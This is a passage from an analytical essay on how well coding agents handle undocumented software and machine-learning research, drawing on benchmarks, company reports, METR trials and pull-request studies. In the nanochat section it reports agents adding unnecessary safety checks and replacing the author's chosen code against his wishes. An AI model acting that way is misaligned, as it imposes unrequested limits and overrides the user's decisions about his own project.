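The gap between the first two columns of scores matters for automation. An agent that completes two thirds of a change may save an engineer time, but the engineer still has to find out what is missing. Opus 5.5 received full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on every attempt for only 9, so it can't reliably complete most of the tasks it sometimes completes.

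Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found difficult, so the low scores don't mean that agents fail at most unfamiliar work. On DeepSWE, another benchmark that uses tasks in public projects with original, unpublished solutions, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. Agents can therefore make many changes whose solutions nobody has published. Most of these changes are probably new instances or new combinations of known methods (steps 1 and 2 on the novelty scale), so the results provide little evidence about new methods.

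The projects were also public. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that much of the code is probably in the models' training data and call it "familiar-looking code". The agents had to navigate a large project, but their models had probably been trained on an earlier version of it.

The benchmark also does not test for knowledge that is written nowhere. Its tasks can depend on habits that an agent can discover by reading the project, but not on facts missing from both the project and the request. The payroll program that must finish before four in the morning would break this rule unless the code or the request included the deadline. The rule makes the benchmark fair, but it leaves out a kind of missing documentation that engineers often face at work.

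### Changes that a maintainer would accept

The people who maintain a project want a change to pass tests, but also to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and include tests that would catch future mistakes. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether maintainers would accept an agent's work. More than 20 experienced developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

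The requests are informal, and agents are also scored on requirements they should be able to infer. In one kind of task, the request describes a bug in one part of the program, and a closely related part has the same bug. A thorough engineer would fix it in both places. An agent that fixes only the part mentioned in the request has followed the instructions but left the program broken.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a faster version of a Python library for comparing networks. The request lists the functions to include and leave out, gives the version to imitate, and requires the result to be at least 5,000 times as fast. In Cognition's experience, models have become very good at following such detailed specifications but still have trouble inferring what a user wants.

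In October 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%, Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, and the other four models in Cognition's table scored between 17.7% and 24.3%. The scores are weighted, and a solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, so they are not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would accept.

On the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and the open model Kimi K3 44.2%. Kimi K3 dropped to 17.7% on the new version, and the gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to 28. The wider gap could come from the unstated requirements, which Cognition emphasised more in version 2.0, from the larger tasks, or from both. The new solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the projects are 25% larger, so weaker models might have fallen behind even if the requests had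 stated every requirement.

A cleaner test would give agents the same FrontierCode tasks twice, once with the informal request and once with every requirement written down. The difference in score would show how much leaving requirements unwritten hurts performance. The experiments with SymPy and with rewritten bug reports suggest that the effect could be large, but those tasks were much smaller.

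### Separating the specification from the public record

MirrorCode and ProgramBench are the clearest comparison because both use public programs whose source code the models could have seen. The amount of public material about the programs therefore can't easily explain why Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench. The visible tests and the choice of programs are likelier causes, and both count against the strong claim that little besides documentation matters.

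The opposite comparison would keep the specification equally good and vary the public record. For whole programs, the only such comparison in these benchmarks is MirrorCode's use of Go and Ada, which varies the public record on the language but not on the program. A company could vary that too by asking an agent to rebuild a program whose source code the company has never published, giving it the manual, some example tests and the ability to run the program. If agents rebuilt such programs as often as public ones of the same size and kind, the public record on the program would matter very little. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code.

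Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from the private software of real companies, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the internet. Eight combinations of model and agent software made 80 attempts each, or 640 in total. The best result was 38.8%, or about 31 successes, by Claude Fable 5.1.

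Those successes show that an agent can sometimes do important work in a program with no public record. The failures are harder to interpret, because work on private programs often also depends on unwritten knowledge. Because there are only ten tasks, a different selection could also change the score considerably. Even on ExpertCrowd-SWE, which has 100 tasks, the choice of tasks caused two to ten times as much uncertainty as chance differences between attempts.

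Comparing scores across benchmarks does not solve the problem. Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of its attempts on private code but earned full credit on only 8.6% of its attempts in ExpertCrowd-SWE's public projects. This gap is much more likely to exist because ExpertCrowd-SWE's makers picked tasks that models tend to fail than because agents do better without a public record.

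## Machine-learning research: carrying out known methods and finding new ones

Much of the work in a machine-learning research project is familiar, even though better ways to train neural networks are the standard example of programming that nobody has documented. Suppose a team wants to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from three hours to two. Someone has to choose that goal, think of a change that might help, write the code, run the training and work out whether the gain is real. Only the change might need to be new, and the team can often take it from a paper.

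### The parts of a research project

Joe Kwon, who researches catastrophic risks, and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho have proposed a list of more than 60 tasks that make up research at leading AI companies. The list, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), is divided into six phases. The table applies these phases to the team that wants faster training. Its ratings are rough and could differ for another project.

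| Phase | In the example | What the public record holds | Can a computer check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Work on speed rather than accuracy | Little about what this team should do | No |
| Design | Think of a change to the training procedure | Many known techniques | Only after someone has built and run it |
| Build | Write the change into the team's code | Papers and code for known techniques | Partly, since a subtle error may only make training a little worse |
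| Run | Start the training and watch for faults | Manuals for common tools | Mostly |
| Analyze | Decide whether the gain is real, and why | Textbooks on statistics and experiments | Partly, by repeating the run |
| Communicate | Write up the result | Countless examples | No |

A new idea is the least documented part of a research project, but testing one can be cheap. Eight suitable processors rent for about $24 an hour, so a three-hour training run costs about $72, and testing a hundred ideas costs about $7,200. Nobody can test a hundred ideas this way on a model that takes months to train, so researchers try ideas on small models and hope the gains carry over to large ones.

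### Karpathy's agents, before and after

Karpathy's nanochat project provided the best-known evidence against agents' ability to do this kind of work and, five months later, some of the best-known evidence for it. When Karpathy published the project in October 2025, it had about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, and could train a small chatbot in about four hours for around $100. He had tried coding agents on it and called them "net unhelpful", according to programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

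nanochat trains on eight processors at once, which have to combine their results after each step. Programmers normally use a ready-made component for this, but Karpathy had written a shorter routine. He complained that the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. The models also added unnecessary safety checks and used outdated functions.

The agents also could not fit published techniques into nanochat. Patel's example in their interview was RoPE, a common technique for giving a model the order of the words in a text. The agents were therefore failing at the build phase, on known methods in unusual code (step 2 on the novelty scale), so their failure is weak evidence about whether they could have invented anything.

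Agents did help with two parts of nanochat, a routine report and a rewrite in the language Rust of the program that splits text into tokens. Karpathy did not know Rust well, but he had a working Python version and a set of tests, which gave the agent a complete specification and an easy way to check its work.

By the end of January 2026, Karpathy could train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 3.04 hours for about $73. Many of the latest improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. In February, Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

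In March, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent changes the training code, trains a small model and measures the model's error on text outside its training data. If the error falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. Karpathy left the agent running on nanochat for two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026).

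Karpathy had the agent experiment on a model with 12 layers, then applied all 20 changes to one with 24. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains added up and carried over to the larger model. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About 97% of the experiments failed, but each failure used only some computing time because the agent could recognise it at once.

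The improvements that Karpathy described used known methods. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two. nanochat lacked a scaling factor in its attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word matters to the next one. One group of weights also lacked regularisation, a standard way to keep them from growing too large. Both remedies are in textbooks. The agent contributed by finding that nanochat needed them, which nanochat's experienced author had missed.

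Between October and March the models improved, but the task also became easier to check. In October, Karpathy wanted particular changes in a particular style, and he judged the results by reading them. In March, the agent could change almost anything as long as one number went down. nanochat had also been public for five months, so newer models may have seen its code in training. Agents can now improve this code, but it is unclear from these two episodes which of these differences made that possible.

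The same loop works on ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran a version of autoresearch on Liquid, a web template program that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. After about 120 experiments, Liquid was 53% faster on his speed test. Willison largely credits Liquid's 974 tests, which let the agent discard any change that broke something, and a script that turned "make it faster" into a measurable goal. The changes were again familiar tricks, such as storing the text form of the numbers 0 to 999 instead of producing it each time.

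### How much progress needs a new idea

An agent limited to known techniques could contribute little to machine learning if most progress came from inventions. The NanoGPT speedrun, the competition behind modded-nanogpt, offers a way to estimate how much progress inventions account for. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight processors as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup.

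A researcher at METR classified every record with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR (2026) divides the records by where the idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | A faster published version of attention | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | A pattern of connections from an image model | 3.0 times |
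| Invented in the speedrun | Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to give roughly the whole 31-fold speedup. Imported and adapted ideas alone would account for a factor of about 20. The whole speedup is close to five doublings, of which inventions contributed about 0.7. An agent that could only find, adapt and test existing ideas might therefore have achieved most of this progress, if it had picked the right ones.

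Inventions became more important as contestants used up the ideas in the literature. Of the first 20 records, only Muon's came from an invention, but a third of the later ones did. The 1.6 figure also covers only what inventions did for the speedrun, and Muon has been far more valuable outside it. Developers have since used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

The official history credits four of the 77 records partly to AI agents. For example, one agent rewrote a calculation to use memory more efficiently, and another found that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep and none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents cannot invent, because four later records picked at random would include no invention about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴). Each of the four agent records also has a human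 co-author, and the history does not show how much that person contributed or how many attempts failed.

If an agent seemed to invent a method, it would be hard to confirm that the method was new, because the idea could come from a paper in the model's training data that none of the contestants has read. METR suggests starting agents from the latest record, which stops them from copying later versions of the code, but ideas from the wider literature are harder to rule out.

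### Repeating a paper and improving on it

Benchmarks of machine-learning research differ in how much of the answer they supply. CORE-Bench supplies the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to reproduce the paper's results. ResearchCodeBench supplies a paper and its code, but the model has to fill in important passages missing from the code. OpenAI's PaperBench supplies only the paper, and the agent has to write all the code and repeat the experiments. In METR's RE-Bench, the agent starts with working code and tries to improve the code's score, so there is no published answer to reproduce.

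The early results did not follow the order that documentation would predict. In 2025, the best models filled in less than 40% of the missing code in ResearchCodeBench, and the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, although the papers described every method. On RE-Bench, from 2024, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32. The benchmarks use different scales, but at least for short tasks, improving something measurable did not seem harder for agents than carrying out a described method.

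These models are now old, and agents have become much better at repeating published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, reports that success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is the easiest of the four in one respect, because the original code already exists and the agent mainly has to get it running.

More can go wrong when a model has only the paper to work from. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a test its author often gives models, based on another paper by the same author. That paper's program, only about 500 lines long, evolves 3D shapes until they look like a chosen object, such as an elephant. Newer models could start from a link to the paper and a one-line request, while older ones had needed paragraphs of instructions. But the newer models still struggled to install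 the image model that scores the shapes, pursued wrong explanations for errors and misjudged the pictures. These obstacles have little to do with whether the method is documented.

Progress has been even faster on tasks where the goal is to improve a score. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

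Agents made much less progress on Greenblatt's AI research task than on Anthropic's, probably because experts had already optimised Greenblatt's heavily, whereas a person can make Anthropic's starting code run four times as fast in a day. An agent can work through known improvements much faster than a person, but once they run out, it has to find new ones.

### What counts as advancing a method

People who disagree about whether AI can advance machine learning often have different achievements in mind. The easiest is a gain on a fixed metric, such as Anthropic's 52-fold speedup. A harder one is a technique that also works elsewhere, such as Muon. The hardest is a new research direction that changes what other people work on. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, opened one.

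A large gain on a metric may not lead to a useful technique. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the question of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by

R = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% would give R = 0.5.

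Two human researchers scored 0.23 in about a week, and the AI agents scored 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the people, and cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, while the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. Their work went beyond tuning, and they had no published solution to follow. But Anthropic found that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so the agents may have learned to do well on this test without finding a generally better way to supervise models.

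The autoresearch changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, which is limited evidence that they transfer. But that model was still tiny, and the changes corrected faults specific to nanochat, such as the lack of a scaling factor that another team's code might already include.

### Which research tasks agents complete at OpenAI

Records from inside an AI company cover a wider range of work than benchmarks do. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), from OpenAI, used Epoch AI's phases to classify what the company's researchers ask coding agents to do. Agents were writing much more research code than in January, and researchers were also using them more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

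OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded by having an AI system examine their sessions and judge the outcomes, excluding sessions where the outcome was uncertain. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably take a person four to eight hours.

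OpenAI's second report under that title (November 2026) uses an updated method and counts only tasks completed without human intervention as successes. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed. For example, if agents still completed 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 19% to 51% would raise their overall rate from 23% to 46%. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, since OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating more complex work than before.

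The breakdown by kind of work covers August to mid-October. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad kinds of work and others are single tasks.

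| Work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Differences in public documentation do not explain this order. Serving code is at the bottom, although several widely used programs for serving models are open source, with manuals and long public discussions. Monitoring is at the top, although OpenAI's training runs and the systems around them are private. OpenAI's own serving code is private too, so both tasks depend on internal documents and unwritten knowledge.

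How easily work can be checked is no better a predictor of which tasks are hard to automate. An engineer can test whether serving code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs, at least under light use, but may need days to find out whether an agent was right to report that a training run looks healthy.

Novelty fits a little better, because watching a run is routine, while a new model may need a kind of serving code that nobody has written. But launching a run is also routine, and agents succeeded at it only 35% of the time.

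A simpler division fits all eight rows. In the top four, the agent mostly reads something and reports on it, while in the bottom four it has to change or operate a complicated system that then has to work. One uncorrected mistake can ruin a launch, but an analysis with a small mistake may still be useful. The scoring could also widen the gap, because a crashed training run is an obvious failure, while an AI judge may accept a plausible analysis that is wrong. Tasks that are easy to check could then have lower measured success rates because more of their failures are caught. The researchers' complaints make this a real possibility, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished work often contained mistakes that people had to correct.

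None of the rows is about inventing a method. The figures show that agents are unreliable at much of the ordinary engineering in AI research, but not whether they would do even worse at finding new ideas.

### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers credited people with every idea they named and said that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers (who work on the first stage of training, on large collections of text) said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya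 completan casi la* (2026) reported.

This is the best evidence here that AI has contributed to new training methods at a leading company. It relies on a few people's memories of who thought of what. The ideas are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were new methods or clever combinations of old ones. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Several interviewees thought agents had poor research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

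Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 points in real sessions where a researcher took an unproductive detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

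Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so a model could win just by avoiding their detour. The results therefore do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative because every model faced the same moments, though a related model did all the judging. Avoiding a bad next step is also much easier than choosing a question that will matter in two years. When agents chose their own topics in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, AI reviewers rated the novelty of the resulting papers as low.

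AI can speed up research considerably without having the main ideas. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI, which it found they used mainly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

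Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved.

Anthropic argues that a lack of original ideas would not hold AI research back much, because ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this, since known ideas produced most of the gain. But competitors could draw on years of published research, and someone had to come up with those ideas first.

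The speedup depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If people spend 10% of a project's time choosing directions and agents make everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.10 + 0.90/10 = 0.19 of the original time, making it about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only ten times as fast. This assumes that computing power is not the limit and that people need no extra time to direct and check the additional experiments. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

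## Coding agents in everyday engineering work

Most programmers maintain software that other people also work on, for users who seldom say exactly what they want. Benchmarks leave out much of this. Field trials and records of real use include it, but they are less controlled. People choose their own tasks, and unwritten knowledge, unclear goals and slow reviews tend to occur in the same projects, so their effects are hard to separate.

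### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known field trial tested tools that are now outdated, but its researchers investigated the causes of its results unusually thoroughly. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged ten years old and over 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs and features of up to two hours each, and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

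The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found S = 0.19 after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. A job of 100 minutes therefore took about 119 minutes with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

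Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it too much. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The developers also relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and they were already experts at much of the work.

The evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from the developers' comments. One compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, and found this very hard to explain to a model. Nobody measured how much of the delay came from such gaps, or wrote the knowledge down to see whether the delay would disappear.

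In the second half of the trial, developers rated beforehand how often they had done each kind of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. It could help a lot on unfamiliar work. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time thought that AI had saved three hours.

This fits the documentation claim, because when experts consult manuals for a task, the task is documented, and the model was probably trained on the same manuals. But the trial compares the same person with and without AI. Even if the AI did equally well on both kinds of task, it would save more time on the unfamiliar ones, where the person is slower.

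### The follow-up, and why METR changed the design

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
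| The 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these later figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially for $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and these would have shown a large gain. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

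*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers can tell to some extent which tasks suit AI, so the tasks they held back from the experiment would probably have shown above-average speedups.

The ten returning developers went from a probable slowdown to a possible speedup. Their projects' unwritten knowledge can hardly have shrunk much, so if the change is real, better tools made up for at least some of the knowledge the AI lacked. But the change may not be real, because there were only ten developers, the intervals overlap, and so many tasks were withheld.

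METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It also plans to rely more on usage records, some of which now show much larger effects. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

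### Which changes projects accept

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can either merge into the program or close. Agents have opened millions of pull requests on the website GitHub, and researchers can see what happened to them in a public collection called AIDev.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from five agents, dating from late 2024 to mid-2025. It includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on.

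| Type of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for documentation and maintenance than for features and fixes. But *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that acceptance hardly differed by type of change in iOS projects, though it differed clearly in Android ones.

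The second row doesn't support the documentation claim, because a task in which the agent writes documentation isn't necessarily well documented itself. The bottom of the table also fits the claim poorly. Books and public projects are full of examples of software tests, yet agents' tests were accepted less often than their new features.

Performance work ranks lowest, but not because it requires new techniques. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 projects and found that maintainers had merged 57% of the closed ones. Repeated calculations and redundant data processing caused 44% of the problems. The most common remedy was caching, a standard textbook technique that stores a result for reuse.

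### Why acceptance is not ability

People don't choose at random which work to give to agents. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) sorted 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 Python projects into 24 kinds of work. Documentation, updates to outside libraries, and tests were the most common. Changes to software licences and access tokens were the rarest, and the researchers suspect that developers consider them too sensitive to hand over. Yet these two had some of the highest merge rates, while adding new functions had one of the lower ones. This is probably because the few licence changes that people delegate are small and simple, not because agents are better at licensing than at programming.

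The project also affects the result. In the same data, maintainers merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 76% of those from Claude Code. After Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between projects, Claude Code did better, though this difference could be due to chance. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of performance fixes rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, while the type of problem and the evidence for the fix made no detectable difference. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) describes a version of AIDev with 71,677 pull requests. Codex wrote half of them, so an average across the dataset largely reflects how people use Codex.

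A rejection doesn't always mean that the agent failed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 35.7% of 353 rejected pull requests showed a visible failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had process problems, such as being duplicates or going stale, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. Human pull requests are sometimes rejected too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 83.8% for pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% for human ones.

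Acceptance can also overstate an agent's ability if nobody checks its work carefully. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that in 34.5% of cases, people later deleted nothing from the files to which an agent had added accepted text. The text may have been good, or people may not have read it closely, and tests don't catch errors in a manual.

### Projects and jobs

Some engineers think that success at single tasks, such as pull requests, is weak evidence of success at whole projects. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman compares two projects he helped lead. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Dozens of engineers worked on Scalyr, a system for searching the records that large web services produce, over ten years,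 for a total of about 100 person-years.

Scalyr needed skills that the smaller project did not. Newman had to look for a pattern in a month of breakdowns so that one change could prevent a class of them. When its largest customer left, the company spent months working out what it was good at, then years rebuilding the product around that. Each task also taught the engineers something about the system that helped them with later tasks. A company loses that learning if it gives every task to a new agent that forgets everything afterwards.

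A team could try to write all of this down. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* argues that this probably wouldn't work, because it would take millions of words and because people often don't realise they know something until a task calls for it. An agent that stopped to ask about every gap would be unbearably slow, so it guesses, and some guesses are wrong. The best counterargument, which the essay also gives, is that future agents might read a company's entire history of messages, meetings and code changes, which would contain much of what nobody put in a manual.

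Newman was writing when AI had an even chance of completing a two-hour task, and agents have since done months of work on easily checked software. But his argument is about decisions whose consequences take years to appear. If he is right, the size of a project matters even when every part of it is familiar. One reader, who does research on language models, reversed the usual ordering by arguing that most research projects at AI companies are easier to automate than the whole of software engineering because they last three or four months.

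For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three real tasks.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Forecast date for even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | Worked, but gave wrong figures and lacked features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data | Readable, but with so many small errors that a rewrite was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
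| Copy a finished article to two websites | Copied the main text to one site, then invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

One person made these attempts, using models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They are more useful as a test of what makes a task hard. The copying job takes a person about two hours and needs no ideas, and anyone can see whether the footnotes match. The agents failed because they were bad at operating a web browser, which has nothing to do with how well the task is documented or how easily the result can be checked. For the web page, Claude had the published paper and the original page to work from but still got the figures wrong.

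Only the article depended heavily on unwritten knowledge, in this case the taste of Epoch AI's writer, which two rounds of feedback with about forty comments did not convey. The writer attributed some of the trouble to missing context about that taste, but also some to weak data analysis and graphs. The writer expected slower progress on the article than on the web page, partly because good writing is hard to measure, so AI companies cannot easily train for it.

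### Written knowledge and young workers' jobs

Economists have proposed a version of the documentation claim for the whole labour market. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and two co-authors, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), suggest that AI replaces the book learning at the core of formal education more easily than the tricks people pick up through experience. Young workers have mostly book learning to offer, so AI should hurt them first.

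Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use ADP payroll records of millions of US workers, up to June 2026, to compare employment by age and by how exposed occupations are to AI. They find no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest, which gives the 19% gap (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not cut their pay.

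The gap has grown since July 2025, when it was 15%, according to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The new edition also examines the type of knowledge directly. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that employment fell among younger workers in occupations that rely on courses, manuals and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations learned through practice and mentoring.

The economists call these patterns descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. They have tested several rival explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs or account for remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was common, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP records do. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The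 Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Both results can be true if young people who miss out on exposed jobs find other work.

Even if AI is causing the gap, written knowledge may not explain why. Companies tend to give beginners small, clearly defined tasks and have a senior colleague check the results. AI could be taking over those tasks because they are clear and already checked, and the payroll records would look much the same either way. The gap also persists when computing jobs are excluded, so it is evidence about office work in general more than about programming.

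### Missing knowledge, unclear goals or costly checks

Little of the difficulty in these records comes from work being too new to have a public record, since nearly all of it uses popular languages and known methods. There is stronger evidence that the difficulty comes from unclear requests and from results that take a lot of effort to check. Unwritten knowledge clearly contributes too, but it is hard to separate from unclear requests, because writers often make requests unclear by leaving out what they assume everybody knows.

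In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) collected 3,180 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent and the written requests behind them. Sayagh used GPT-5-mini to score each written request on 32 criteria, then compared how often the pull requests were merged when the written request scored high or low.

| Feature of the request | Difference in merge rate, in percentage points |
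|---|---|
| Contains everything needed to act on it | +16.7 |
| Small enough for a single change | +16.4 |
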